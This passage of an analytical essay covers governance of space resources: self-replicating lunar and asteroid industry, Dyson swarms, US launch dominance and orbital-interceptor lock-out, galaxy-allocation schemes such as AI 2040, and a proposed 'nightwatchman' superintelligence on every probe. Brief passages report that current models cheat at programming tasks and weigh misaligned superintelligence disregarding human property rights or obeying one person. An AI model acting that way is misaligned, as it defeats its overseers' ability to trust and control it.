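MacAskill worries that a company might exhaust one crater or asteroid after another without claiming to own any of them, and end up controlling most of the valuable resources. He proposes getting such de facto grabs recognised in advance as illegal, just as a formal claim would be.

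The existing texts leave room for a limit on how much one party may take. Article II already covers appropriation by use and occupation as well as by claims. The Accords state only that extraction is not *inherently* appropriation, so a signatory could accept one ice mine and still object when a single company had taken half the ice at the pole. A numerical limit would make the rule easier to apply. For instance, nobody could take more than a tenth of the known ice there without wider consent.

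Any such reading would probably not survive if the stakes became very large. A party can leave the Outer Space Treaty with one year's notice, and the United States has left a similar agreement before. In 2002 it withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which banned space-based missile defences, because the government decided that it needed better defences. A country that expected to control most of the solar system's industry would have a far stronger motive to leave. It might also stay in the treaty, since its lawyers could argue that the new reading was never binding.

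Even a rule that never restrained the leader could prompt other countries to intervene, especially at the start. A mining company would then still depend on customers, insurers and launch sites on Earth, which governments have power over. Leaving the law vague is also dangerous. 80,000 Hours warns that competition in space, or even just ambiguity about liability, could raise the risk of war between great powers or start an arms race in anti-satellite weapons.

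### Industry that builds more of itself

The space business makes up about 0.6% of the world economy today, mostly through services such as communications and navigation, according to a figure that Forethought cites. A lunar mine would grow only as fast as somebody on Earth paid for and launched more machines.

AI could change this if robots learned to make solar panels, furnaces and more robots out of lunar soil or asteroids. The industry would then supply most of its own growth, and the faster it grew, the more a head start would be worth. An industry that doubles every month becomes 2¹² = 4,096 times as large in a year. If a rival starts a year later with identical machines and grows at the same rate, the first industry stays 4,096 times as large as the rival for as long as both keep growing at that rate.

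| Doubling time | Value of a one-year head start | Time needed for a 1,000-fold lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4,096-fold | 10 months |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 6.7 years |
| 2 years | 1.4-fold | 20 years |

A reader who commented on Stone's post calculated that a million-tonne colony doubling every month could take apart Mercury in about four years. Stone thinks the robots might build solar collectors even faster, in days or weeks, but expects that some scarce input would slow them down, perhaps a material for computers or the argon that some spacecraft engines use. He estimates that an actor who launched a first batch of collectors would have about 80 times as many after four years, which implies a slower doubling time of roughly eight months. If the first batch had cost $500 million, a rival who noticed after four years would need to spend $40 billion to catch up.

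Nobody has built a factory that can copy itself from raw rock, so all these figures are guesses. Even at the fastest rate, such a factory would take a while to matter on Earth. An outpost of 1,000 tonnes that doubled every month would reach about four million tonnes after a year, and the world already makes more steel than that in a day. To match the mass of everything people have ever built, roughly a trillion tonnes, the outpost would need 30 doublings, which would take two and a half years at one month per doubling or 20 years at eight months.

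Sunlight would power the growth. A Dyson swarm is a large number of solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³. Even a partial swarm that caught a thousandth of the sunlight and turned a tenth of that into electricity would supply about two billion times as much power as people use now. Stone's estimate for such a partial swarm is lower, at 700 million times as much energy as Earth, but still far more than current use.

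### Three chances to win everything

Stone divides the competition for the long-term future into three stages. In the first, someone might dominate Earth, through the most powerful AI or through machines that copy themselves. If nobody does, someone might dominate the solar system by building a Dyson swarm. If nobody does that either, the competition moves to other stars. He guesses that the first stage will settle about 70% of the long-term future, the second about 30%, and the third almost none.

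He discounts the third stage because it depends on the second. If one actor sends a probe to the nearest star while another stays to build a swarm, the probe still needs powerful lasers to accelerate it. Whoever controls the Sun's energy could interfere with those lasers and later launch far more probes.

Stone illustrates the second stage with a story in which nobody sets out to conquer anything. AI makes robots much better around 2030, countries build lunar bases, and the American view that companies may keep what they mine prevails. One or two companies come to lead asteroid mining. One of them starts making solar panels in space to power its mines, and uses the extra power to mine material for more panels. By the time others react, it has a lead of about five years. Stone asks readers when the outcome became inevitable. It is hard to name a point, because every step looks like ordinary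 business.

Several things might prevent two or more builders from settling into a balance. A rival could shade everyone else's collectors by placing its own closer to the Sun, so each builder would keep moving inwards until the equipment overheated. Collectors only millimetres thick would also be hard to see from Earth, and a builder could pass them off as the power supply for a mine. Stone gives only about a 20% chance that anyone could hide a swarm this way, and even then not for long.

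One commenter considered the whole picture unrealistic because the organisations working on the necessary technologies are separate and short of money. The commenter said their work is as far from a self-copying factory in deep space as a medieval blacksmith is from a modern battery plant. An effort larger than the Apollo programme might close the gap, but nobody could keep it secret. This is a strong objection to a secret swarm in the 2030s, but a weaker one to an open project after AI has automated most engineering.

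Stone estimates that construction of a full swarm could begin between 2035 and 2060 and would take between 20 and 60 years. When a reader asked where these numbers came from, Stone said they rested mostly on his own unpublished version of a 2013 calculation by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, and that readers should treat them as a subjective opinion.

The most important objection is that the competition may be decided on Earth. Tom Davidson pointed out in the comments that industry has a lot of room to grow on Earth, so an actor growing faster and faster might dominate everyone without going to space. Another reader added that anyone able to build self-copying factories in space could build them on Earth first, and that no major power would let a rival do so for a year without responding. Stone replied that a weaker country might still overtake the others by investing in space while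 they fought for survival on Earth. But he accepted that the second stage might not matter much, and said he was still trying to work out how often the decisive lead would come from space.

The importance of space resources depends partly on how far ahead the leading country is when growth on Earth nears its limits. One limit is heat, because almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. If they used 60 times as much as now from sources such as nuclear power, the waste heat would equal about 1% of the sunlight that Earth absorbs and would warm the planet by very roughly one degree. That is only six doublings away. If industry doubled every month, a country with a six-month lead would be 64 times as strong as its nearest rival by then, and would hardly need resources from space. If its lead were only a few weeks, several powers would reach the limit almost together, and those behind could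 catch up while the leader slowed down. Space would then decide the outcome, because it would be the only place left to grow.

### Raising the price of entry

A leader might grow faster than others and also try to stop them from following it into space. *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026) estimates what this would cost and how likely it is to succeed. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse know of no earlier attempt to estimate the cost of such a plan, except for interceptor systems, which others had costed for missile defence. They had previously concluded that spreading debris through Earth's orbits to make space unusable for rivals would not work.

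In Stone and colleagues' milder version, soft lock-out, the leader uses no force but takes scarce assets first, leaving the rest with worse ones. It might fill the best orbits for solar power with data centres, reserve radio frequencies, or occupy the few lunar sites that have both ice and nearly constant sunlight nearby. They estimate that this would add $49–73 billion to the cost of a comparable presence in space, or only 5–7% of an investment of about $1 trillion.

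The premium looks even smaller when converted into time. A rival that had to pay 7% more would start with an industry about 7% smaller for the same money. It would make up the difference in three days if industry doubled every month, or in a little over three weeks if industry doubled every eight months. Soft lock-out would hardly hinder a superpower, but it could still be unfair to a poor country that wanted a single good site on the Moon.

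### Shooting down rivals' rockets

Hard lock-out uses force. Every rocket climbs slowly out of the atmosphere, full of fuel and easy to see, so an interceptor in orbit could destroy it on the way up. Stone and colleagues put the initial cost of a system of these interceptors at $150–390 billion, at most about two fifths of what the United States spends on defence in a year. Over 20 years the cost rises to $0.6–1.6 trillion, presumably because satellites in low orbits need replacing every few years.

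The United States already plans something similar for missile defence. The Trump administration's Golden Dome is supposed to include interceptors in orbit that hit missiles while their engines are still burning, and one estimate puts the programme's cost over 20 years at about $1.2 trillion. The idea goes back to a 1961 Air Force project, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes the current plan as more or less a revival of Brilliant Pebbles, a design from the Reagan era's missile defence programme. None of the earlier projects put a working system in orbit. Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* notes that the constellation Golden Dome needs does not exist yet either, though companies are competing to build it.

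The system needs so many interceptors because each one, in low orbit, circles Earth about every 90 minutes and spends most of that time far from any given launch site. An interceptor that flies at five kilometres a second and has 200 seconds to reach its target can cover a circle with a radius of 1,000 kilometres, or about 1/160 of Earth's surface. If the interceptors are evenly spread, the leader would need about 160 of them to have one within reach of the site on average. If the rival launched ten rockets at once, the leader would need 1,600.

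These round numbers make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. The leader could choose orbits that pass over the rival's sites more often, and a rocket bound for orbit burns for longer than most missiles, which gives an interceptor more time. But the leader would still need many more interceptors for each rocket the rival adds to a salvo, and the rival can fill some of its rockets with sand.

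Stone and colleagues based their cost estimate on today's fixed launch sites. A rival could build more sites, or launch from ships at sea, as China already does. It could also shoot down the interceptors with anti-satellite weapons, or threaten war on Earth. The leader would have to withstand all this until its industry in space grew large enough to dominate everyone, growth that Stone and colleagues call an "industrial explosion". Its interceptors would also have to keep up with any new weapons the rival designed with AI.

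These difficulties explain how Stone and colleagues divide their probabilities. They give about 10% to a baseline case in which the balance of power in space reflects the balance on Earth. They give about 85% to a serious case in which industry in space compounds into a big lead and lock-out adds a little to that lead, but a rich follower could still recover. The remaining 5% or so goes to hard lock-out that gives somebody a decisive strategic advantage.

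The 5% covers only lock-out, which they chose as the most concrete danger, and they accept that space could lead to dominance in other ways. This is one reason it is so much lower than the 30% Stone gave to the solar system stage as a whole. The 85% looks high unless it is conditional on AI having already made self-expanding industry possible. If space remained a fraction of a percent of the economy, the baseline case would be far more likely than 10%.

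The term "first mover" is also ambiguous. McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas, in *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain*, complain that military planners often use the term without defining it. One country might be the first to occupy the best lunar sites, another the first to deploy interceptors, and a third the first to build a self-copying factory. Lock-out is most dangerous if one country is first in all three.

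### America's lead in launches

The United States is currently the obvious candidate to arrive first and exclude others. In Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (10 November 2026), Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why it might have around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship, SpaceX's giant reusable rocket, is flying regularly. They also ask whether it could use this lead to stop others from following.

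A lead of 99 to 1 equals between six and seven doublings. If industry in space doubled every month, that lead would be a head start of less than seven months. If it doubled every eight months, the head start would be about four and a half years. So the lead matters most if growth is fairly slow. If growth is very fast, a rival needs to land only one good set of machines early on, and the leader would have to stop nearly every rocket to prevent that.

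Parrack and Davidson also discuss indirect advantages of launch capacity. A country that launches more often can test more designs and improve its space robots sooner. Once it makes things in space, it no longer has to lift that mass from Earth. They consider whether launch capacity could compensate the United States if China pulled ahead in industry on the ground, as it might, given how much more it manufactures.

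The 99% figure is a forecast, and the launch business in 2026 looks much less secure. *Coming to terms with the end of the Falcon 9* (Foust, 2026) reports that companies at a September conference in Paris complained that they could not find rockets. SpaceX had in effect stopped selling commercial flights on the Falcon 9, its older workhorse, and two American alternatives, New Glenn and Vulcan, were grounded. *ULA Investigating Low Booster Performance in Vulcan Launch Failure* (2026) reports that Vulcan flew again on 15 November and failed, the first launch failure in its maker's history. New Glenn and Vulcan use engines from the same manufacturer.

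American dominance is therefore mostly SpaceX's dominance, and it depends on one new rocket, Starship. The lead will shrink if Starship falls short of expectations, but if it succeeds, the head of SpaceX may have as much say as the US president over who gets to orbit.

On 14 September 2026 the Secretary of the Air Force, Troy Meink, announced that the United States had deployed weapons in orbit. *Spacepower without ownership* (Moalem, 2026) describes this as the first public confirmation by a Pentagon official. Meink did not say what the weapons are or how they work, so outsiders cannot tell whether they could threaten a rocket during launch.

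A single surprise attack would probably not be enough to keep others out. In *The myth of the space Pearl Harbor*, Gilbert, Bazilian and Matisek (2026) argue that a war in space would be one of attrition, won by the side that could keep launching replacements. They think American industry is too consolidated and buys new systems too slowly to do this. If they are right, keeping others out would require, above all, a large launch lead that could survive the loss of factories and launch pads. Parrack and Davidson list jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites among the ways a rival could respond.

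Nuclear weapons make a lock-out especially risky. Interceptors that can stop every space rocket can probably stop many missiles too, so Russia or China might see them as an attempt to remove its nuclear deterrent, and might threaten war before the system was finished. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but not use it. Space would then stay open at first, but a later president could quickly change the policy.

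The possibility of exclusion could affect politics even if nobody fires an interceptor. If China feared being excluded, it would have a reason to seek an agreement on sharing space while it could still make the attempt damaging for the United States, which could ask for something in return. Parrack and Davidson suggest that launch dominance might shape a grand bargain between the two countries for this reason, even without a space race.

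### Which assumptions move the estimates most

These probabilities are judgements by people who know the subject, but there are no past cases to check them against. The 5% is especially sensitive to its assumptions because it depends on several things all going the leader's way. To use invented numbers, if a decisive lock-out requires five independent conditions and each has a 55% chance, all five will hold about 5% of the time. Raising each chance to 70% increases the total to 17%, and lowering each to 40% reduces it to 1%. Few people could say with confidence whether 40%, 55% or 70% is right.

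Whether the first to arrive could exclude others probably depends most on how fast it could grow in space. If it doubled in size every month and kept everyone else out for ten months, it would be about 1,000 times as large as a rival that started afterwards. If doubling took two years, it would have to keep rivals out for 20 years to gain the same lead, and they would have all that time to find a way past it.

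Cheaper launches make interceptors cheaper, but they also help a rival to send up more rockets at once, so the effect depends on the difference between the two sides' costs. If only SpaceX can launch for $100 a kilogram, it becomes easier to lock out rivals. But most of that advantage disappears if Chinese companies copy its reusable rockets within a few years, as several are trying to do.

Launch costs also determine whether it makes sense to build orbital data centres, which could be what brings large-scale industry to space. Google, SpaceX and Blue Origin all have plans for them. The main attraction is energy. Some orbits stay in almost permanent sunlight, and a square metre there yields about five to seven times as much usable solar power as on the ground. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) quotes Elon Musk's prediction that space will be the cheapest place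 for AI within two or three years.

By a rough calculation, the cost of computing in space depends heavily on the launch price. A kilowatt of computing uses 43,800 kilowatt-hours in five years, which costs about $2,600 at six cents each. If the panels, radiators and other equipment for that kilowatt weigh ten kilograms, launching them at $1,500 per kilogram costs $15,000, nearly six times as much as the electricity they save. At $260 per kilogram the two costs are equal, but this leaves out the price of the equipment and the difficulty of repairing it.

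In their Forethought analysis, Parrack and Moorhouse consider it unlikely that orbital data centres will reach a meaningful scale before 2030. According to Forethought's summary, they think that cooling is less of an obstacle than most people assume, and that if Starship makes launches cheap enough, solar power in orbit could eventually cost less than any energy source on Earth. In that case, companies would fill the sunniest orbits for ordinary commercial reasons, without planning to exclude anyone. They would also pay for the rockets, robots and experience that a larger space industry would need. If data centres stay on the ground, a country that wants to build that industry will need another source of revenue. Lunar ice is not an obvious one, since its main buyers would be others already working in space.

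## How could resources beyond the solar system be divided and the rules enforced?

The most concrete proposals would give everyone a claim on a share of the reachable universe and put an AI on every probe to enforce a short list of rules. People would have to agree on both before the first capable probe leaves.

Almost everything worth dividing lies outside the solar system. The Sun is one of about 10²¹ reachable stars, going by MacAskill and Moorhouse's count of reachable galaxies and stars. Probes are also hard to recall. If a government decided to recall a probe a year after it left at 99% of the speed of light, a radio message would take another 99 years to reach it, and the probe would turn round only if its builders had designed it to.

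Current treaties forbid countries from claiming territory in space, but they contain no procedure for dividing up stars. Waiting to use the stars would leave time to write one, but 80,000 Hours warns that a serious delay may require more international agreement than anyone can get. It sees more promise in deciding in advance how to allocate property and settle disputes over it.

### What a race would waste

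Without an agreement, settlers might burn much of what they own in the rush to get more. Wei Dai, who doubted that humans are good enough at philosophy for a long reflection, illustrates this with two players. Each owns half of one galaxy, worth 0.5, and they compete for a second galaxy worth 1. They divide the second galaxy in proportion to what each spends on the race. If player A spends *a* and player B spends *b*, A ends up with

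(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b).

A should keep spending until another unit costs as much as it brings in. Each unit costs 1 and brings in b/(a + b)², so A stops when

b/(a + b)² = 1.

The players are identical, so they spend the same amount. Setting b = a gives 1/(4a) = 1, or a = 0.25. Each player spends half of what it owned, wins half of the second galaxy and ends with 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. If they had agreed to split the second galaxy and spend nothing, each would have ended with 1.

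The waste grows with more players. If ten players start with 0.1 each, by the same calculation each spends 0.09. Each ends with 0.11 instead of 0.2, and together they use up 90% of the first galaxy to divide the second. An agreement also needs enforcement, because if everyone else spends nothing, one player who cheats can take the whole prize by spending almost nothing.

One reply to Dai is that the players should easily negotiate a deal, since both lose from the race and few people value expansion for its own sake. Dai answers that even an easy negotiation can favour whoever is readiest to cause waste. Suppose B convinces A that it will spend its entire 0.5 unless it gets its way. If B did so, A's best response would be to spend about 0.21, leaving A with 0.59 and B with 0.71. Compared with the ordinary race, B would be only 0.04 worse off, while A would be 0.16 worse off. A should therefore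 accept any deal worth more than 0.59, so B can demand up to 1.41 of the 2 available. Such a deal wastes nothing, but it may give B more than twice as much as A.

A second reply is that using more resources gains very little, because a tiny fraction of a civilisation's resources could send vast numbers of probes at close to the speed of light. The physics mostly supports this. Going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes 3.5 times as much energy per kilogram. On a journey of a billion light-years, ignoring the expansion of the universe, the faster probe arrives about nine million years sooner, which is less than 1% of the travel time.

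Stopping is harder, because even an ideal rocket that turned all its fuel into light would need 13 kilograms of fuel to stop one kilogram from 99% of light speed, and 44 kilograms to stop it from 99.9%. The launcher has to accelerate that fuel too, so raising the speed from 99% to 99.9% takes about 11 times as much energy. With perfectly efficient equipment, launching 10 billion payloads of 1,000 tonnes each at 99.9% of light speed, plus the fuel to stop them, would still take only about 70 years of the Sun's output, a tiny fraction of the roughly five billion years it has left.

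A race for speed alone therefore seems unlikely to waste much. Dai expects more of the waste to come from sending extra colony ships, and warships to escort them. If settlers could also turn a star's mass into energy quickly, they could repeat the race at every galaxy they reached. The people who disagree with him on this admit that they haven't looked into it seriously, and his example assumes that using more resources keeps winning territory.

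Settlers who want to create happy lives can expand just as fast as settlers who care only about expansion, if they claim the most distant galaxies within reach before spending their resources on welfare. This answers another fear some people have about a race, that it would favour settlers who care only about expansion.

### About one galaxy each

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes avoiding a race for space resources by allocating claims in advance. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead and three colleagues wrote it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In their scenario, the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence until 2040, and delegates with superintelligent advisers then negotiate a treaty on space. The team estimates a 5–20% chance that anything like this plan happens.

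The scenario's main text leaves space to an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team feared policymakers in Washington would "get weirded out" by auctions of galaxies.

Each person would get a claim to about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or roughly one galaxy, and could sell it. The supplement suggests a waiting period before any sale, though it calls even this somewhat paternalistic. It also considers releasing resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% after a century, 10% after a millennium and so on. The epilogue has a plan to give 10% of resources to people who behaved altruistically. Owners could largely do as they liked with their share, subject to universal rights, including bans on slavery and torture.

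Releasing resources in stages would let later generations correct early mistakes, and short delays would forfeit very little. The expansion of the universe puts roughly one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies out of range each year, so waiting 1,000 years would lose about one part in five million. But if a tenth of the resources were released at each stage, and each wait were ten times as long as the one before, the last tenth would come after 10 billion years, when most of the galaxies now within reach would be out of range.

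The bans are hard to define precisely. The supplement says advanced AI might need to think for some time to work out exactly what counts as torture or slavery. A reader of *AI 2040* asked why, if the AI systems could solve that problem, the delegates would not ask them what an ideal civilisation looks like before negotiating. A co-author replied that people should leave most of these questions to the AI systems by then. The team had written a detailed scheme to show what the answer might look like. The co-author also agreed that making AI this good at philosophy may be very difficult.

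One reader doubted that it is a good idea to give large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and secular fanatics. A defender of the idea replied that the obvious alternative is an all-out war of ideas, that agreeing to live and let live has worked better than most ways of settling religious conflict, and that dogmas rarely stay the same for more than a few hundred years. But another reader pointed out that believers could lock in their own faith by telling their AI systems to keep them faithful, a danger MacAskill also describes. In that case, the historical record is a poor guide. The defender expected this to affect only a small part of the universe, and suggested a rule that nobody may make a permanent commitment without some awareness of what they would be giving up.

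### Claims that people can sell

A galaxy might be cheap. The world's assets were worth about $500 trillion in early 2026, and the reachable universe contains about as much matter as 20 billion Milky Ways. If buyers spent all their assets on that matter, a galaxy the size of the Milky Way would cost $25,000 on average. Somebody with $100 million could then buy 4,000 of them, or 400,000 if the price were $250.

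It is unclear how many people would sell their claims. One reader thought there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority, even of those who don't care much about their claims. In the scenario, every citizen receives a dividend worth $1.6 million a year by 2035, so few people would need the money. But a claim on a galaxy that no probe will reach for a billion years may seem worth little to its owner.

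The epilogue accepts that some people would buy up other people's galaxies. One critic objected in July 2026 that the scheme would make the wealth inequality of the decade AGI arrives permanent. Luxuries matter less as people get richer, but the critic argues that energy can extend life roughly in proportion to the amount. By this reasoning, a person with one galaxy could live only about a thousandth as long as a person with 1,000.

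The comparison is less troubling than it sounds because, as the critic acknowledges, even the poorer person would live for an extraordinarily long time. How much the gap matters depends on whether a person values the trillionth year as much as the hundredth. The critic's point about incentives doesn't depend on this. If people expect their wealth at the time of AGI to determine what they own forever, they have a strong reason to take reckless bets now and to fight any safety measure that delays their gains. The supplement describes a similar danger, that people who expect bargaining power to decide the division would spend the intelligence explosion competing for position.

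The critic proposes two alternatives. The first is to make shares inalienable, so that nobody may sell them, borrow against them or lease them for a thousand years. The law already treats some things this way. Americans cannot sign away their future Social Security benefits, and many countries ban the sale of organs. Making shares inalienable would prevent a repeat of Russia's voucher privatisation, but it would also block trades that benefit both sides, such as swaps that would let two friends with galaxies in opposite directions become neighbours.

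The second alternative is to allocate by distance. Everything within 1,000 light-years would have an owner now, and a later contest or civic process would assign each further shell of 1,000 light-years. The principle is sensible, but 1,000 light-years is far too short. A sphere of that radius contains very roughly ten million stars, or one for every 800 people alive today. Most of the resources are much farther away, and about half of the reachable galaxies lie in the outermost fifth of the reachable distance.

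Those distant galaxies are also the first to become unreachable, so somebody would have to launch probes towards them long before their shell came up for allocation. Ownership could still be decided after launch, provided the probes were designed to follow later instructions. On a five-billion-year journey at 99% of light speed, again ignoring expansion, a probe could receive instructions sent as late as 50 million years after its launch.

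Later rounds also invite cheating, because if every person gets an equal share, people can increase theirs by copying themselves. Somebody who doubled their copies every month would outnumber ten billion other people in less than three years. The critic suggests counting all copies of a person as one owner, and treating any attempt to force offspring to share their parent's values as a violation of universal rights. Counting copies together prevents the simplest form of cheating, but a copy that has lived separately for 10,000 years might reasonably demand its own share. Fixing the list of owners on a single date would stop the cheating altogether, but anybody born afterwards would get nothing.

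### Would anyone honour the claims?

All these schemes assume that somebody will enforce the claims. *On Owning Galaxies* argues against the popular idea that shares in an AI company will one day buy moons and galaxies, on the grounds that property has always depended on power. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they had better weapons. A misaligned superintelligence would have no reason to give up a galaxy because of an entry in a government database. Several such systems might respect one another's property, as countries often do, but not people's. Even an AI that honoured contracts could probably persuade its owners to sign everything away. And an AI that really cared about humanity's interests would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it appeared.

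*Dos Capital* lists the conditions for investors to end up "owning galaxies". People must remain the main holders of capital and keep making sensible decisions while AI systems outthink them. Governments must never redistribute much. Everyone must respect private property indefinitely, however large the holdings become.

In the discussion of *On Owning Galaxies*, Alexander argues that money might keep its value after superintelligence. He agrees that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned, but he thinks developers may succeed in aligning superintelligence to a specification much like today's, which requires a model to serve its users and obey the law. Such a specification would not require the AI to redistribute all wealth or to obey the chief executive in a coup, and changing it secretly would take a conspiracy. Alexander notes that OpenAI's last two or three alignment teams quit and founded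 competitors, so its chief executive could hardly count on the next one to join a plot. The current system of money might then survive because the people in charge are rich and nobody has time to replace it.

Others in the discussion were unpersuaded. One pointed out that current models still cheat at programming tasks, which suggests that they have not fully absorbed their specifications. Another asked whether a whole company might favour itself over the rest of the world, even if its chief executive could not do so alone. A third put the chance that a superintelligence would ignore present property rights at more than 90%, because it would be misaligned, obey one person, or act on a broad reading of what people value. This commenter gave a 1–2% overall chance that a company's board would still divide control in proportion to shareholdings, as an obvious rule that everyone could accept.

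These are good reasons not to buy AI shares in the hope of owning a galaxy. They are weaker objections to *AI 2040*, which proposes new claims backed by a treaty and aligned AI, and so does not rely on existing property rights surviving unaided. However, the rich could buy those claims only if their wealth still had value when the sales began, so the worry about permanent inequality depends partly on existing property rights surviving.

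One commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* defended some form of property because billions of people have different values, and owning resources lets each of them pursue their own. The commenter suggested that shares of future computing power might be a better unit than particular galaxies. Another commenter argued that nobody should want complete ownership of a galaxy, because the right to keep everyone out includes the right to run torture simulations unseen, and other people would pay a great deal to prevent that. An owner could therefore get much better terms by accepting an audit that proved that little suffering was taking place and revealed nothing else.

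### Dangers to everyone else

A government could carry out such an audit on Earth, but Delaney and Taylor argue in Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) that no distant government could do so across galaxies. If somebody conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and by then they would have little reason to spend resources punishing the conqueror. Empires have held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive, but a message to even the nearest star takes more than four years.

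Delaney and Taylor start from the case in which a settled star can easily defend itself. Most settlements could then ignore a bad neighbour, but Delaney and Taylor describe three harms a single rogue settlement could still cause. It could start a wasteful race for territory, create suffering on a scale far beyond factory farming while its defences stopped anyone from intervening, or destroy everybody else.

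Jordan Stone has catalogued ways the last of these might happen, all of them scientifically uncertain. One is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and if so, some extreme event might tip a small region into a lower one. The change would then spread in all directions at about the speed of light, too fast for any warning to arrive first, and destroy every particle it reached. Damon Binder estimates about a 25% chance that anyone could trigger this deliberately, even with the best technology physics allows.

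With enough settlements, rare failures become almost certain. If 10 billion galaxies had a million settled stars each and one star in a trillion went wrong, there would be 10,000 rogue systems. This reasoning works for races and cruelty because each settlement makes its own choices. Delaney and Taylor acknowledge that it applies differently to vacuum decay. Physics allows vacuum decay either everywhere or nowhere, so adding settlements can never raise the risk above the chance that it is possible at all, which is still about one in four if Binder is right.

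Distance also makes cooperation difficult. Delaney and Taylor imagine that Earl, on Earth, wants copies of himself to exist in the Andromeda galaxy, and that Andy, who lives there, wants Earl to devote some resources to pure pleasure. Both would gain from a trade, but Earl can't tell from Earth what Andy's computers are running. If Andy cheats, Earl may keep his side of the bargain for two million years before he finds out.

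### An enforcer on board

Their solution takes its name from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which protects people and their property and does nothing else. The supplement to *AI 2040* had mentioned the idea in passing. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a superintelligence of the same name, and adds that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple were thinking about something very similar in 2022. Delaney and Taylor set out how it could work among the stars:

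1. Every probe that leaves the solar system carries a nightwatchman, a superintelligence that enforces a narrow universal code. The code protects property and forbids destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering.
2. After arrival, the nightwatchman keeps a decisive strategic advantage over the settlers. It may have to monitor their industry and any new superintelligence they build.
3. It stops any further probe that does not carry a copy of the nightwatchman or that breaks the rules against racing.
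4. It, or a trusted delegate, audits how settlers use computing power and other resources, in order to prevent forbidden acts.
5. If settlers ask, it enforces their contracts with people in other star systems. It might also collect taxes for shared purposes, such as defence against aliens.
6. It accepts changes to the code from legitimate authorities, for example after a universal vote or when someone discovers a new way to destroy the universe.

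In everything else, settlers would govern themselves. Slow probes, or ones that cannot copy themselves, could safely leave without a nightwatchman, but nobody yet knows exactly which probes would be safe. A mistake would be hard to correct. If a rogue probe left at 99% of light speed and a pursuer followed a year later at 99.9%, the pursuer would need 110 years to catch it. By then the rogue probe could have reached any star within 110 light-years and started to build.

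The code would also need enforcers that almost never fail. Delaney and Taylor want the expected number of failures, across every settlement and the whole future, to be well below one. With 10¹⁶ settled stars, each nightwatchman would need less than a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of ever failing. Backups can make failures from random hardware faults that rare, but they don't protect against design mistakes that every copy shares.

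### The price of the nightwatchman

Delaney and Taylor call their proposal "a lock-in event". A code that is too broad or too hard to change could end moral progress, while one that is too narrow or too easy to change would let rogue settlers find a loophole or rewrite the rules. They want people to reflect carefully before deciding on the final version, and perhaps to delay expansion until the technology is nearly mature and the dangers are better known. They also think their scheme may be close to the minimum lock-in needed to prevent a catastrophe.

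Updates by vote would be extremely slow. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so counting one galaxy's votes could take 100,000 years, and the most distant settlements would eventually stop receiving messages. The update channel is also an obvious target, since anyone who could forge the result of a vote would control every nightwatchman that accepted it.

Identical nightwatchmen would share any fault, and they would have overwhelming power everywhere. Using different designs makes it less likely that all of them are flawed, but more likely that at least one is. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. With a single design, every settlement has a 1% chance of having a flawed enforcer, and they would all have it together. With ten independent designs, a flaw in all ten is practically impossible, but the chance of a flaw in at least one rises to about 10%. Using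 ten designs is safer if a flawed nightwatchman harms only its own star system. If one unguarded system can trigger vacuum decay, using ten designs raises the risk of catastrophe almost tenfold.

Putting three different designs on each probe and requiring two to agree might handle both problems. If their flaws were independent, the chance that at least two designs were flawed would be about 0.03%, but engineers who trained them by similar methods could easily give them the same flaw. The three would also have to monitor one another as closely as they monitored the settlers.

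The last drawback is surveillance. A nightwatchman would have to detect superweapons, unauthorised launches and attempts to disable it, which might mean monitoring every large industrial site around every settled star. Delaney and Taylor accept that some people would find such a future less free and less valuable. They suggest matching the scrutiny to the danger, so that nobody could hide work on vacuum decay but minor tax evasion might go unpunished. The nightwatchmen might also switch off once the expansion of the universe has carried the galaxies so far apart that a disaster in one can't reach another. Most people might live after that point, free of the surveillance but with nothing to protect them from cruelty within their own galaxy.

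Delaney and Taylor think no present government should have such powers, because a system that finds terrorists can find dissidents too. They think engineers will probably learn to build AI that provably enforces a precise mandate and does nothing more. They "would probably oppose" their own proposal if strong guarantees of this kind turn out to be impossible. This condition is demanding because, even if a proof establishes that a program follows its formal rules, somebody still has to write a formal rule for suffering. The supplement to *AI 2040* leaves the definition of torture to future superintelligence.

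A reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggested experimenting inside the solar system first. People could increase their resources tenfold, see what went wrong, and repeat, instead of each receiving a ten-billionth of the universe at once. Going from present energy consumption to the Sun's full output would take about 13 such steps. Early nightwatchmen could police those steps while people were still close enough to notice a fault. But the test would be safe only if people could overrule the nightwatchmen, and nobody on board could overrule the version that finally left the solar system.

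## Which of these questions can be studied productively now, and by whom?

The best reason to leave these questions alone is that AI may soon study them far better than people can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three people spend this year on a question, and that in five years AI systems can do the work of 3,000 such people. The AI systems could then repeat the year's work in about nine hours, so the three people would have achieved almost nothing unless somebody had used their results in the meantime.

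This argument is strong for some of the questions and weak for others. Research is most useful now if somebody will soon make a decision that depends on it and if evidence could prove the researcher wrong. Lawyers, political scientists and engineers could do most of that research, while the question of how to divide the galaxies can probably wait.

### When waiting makes sense

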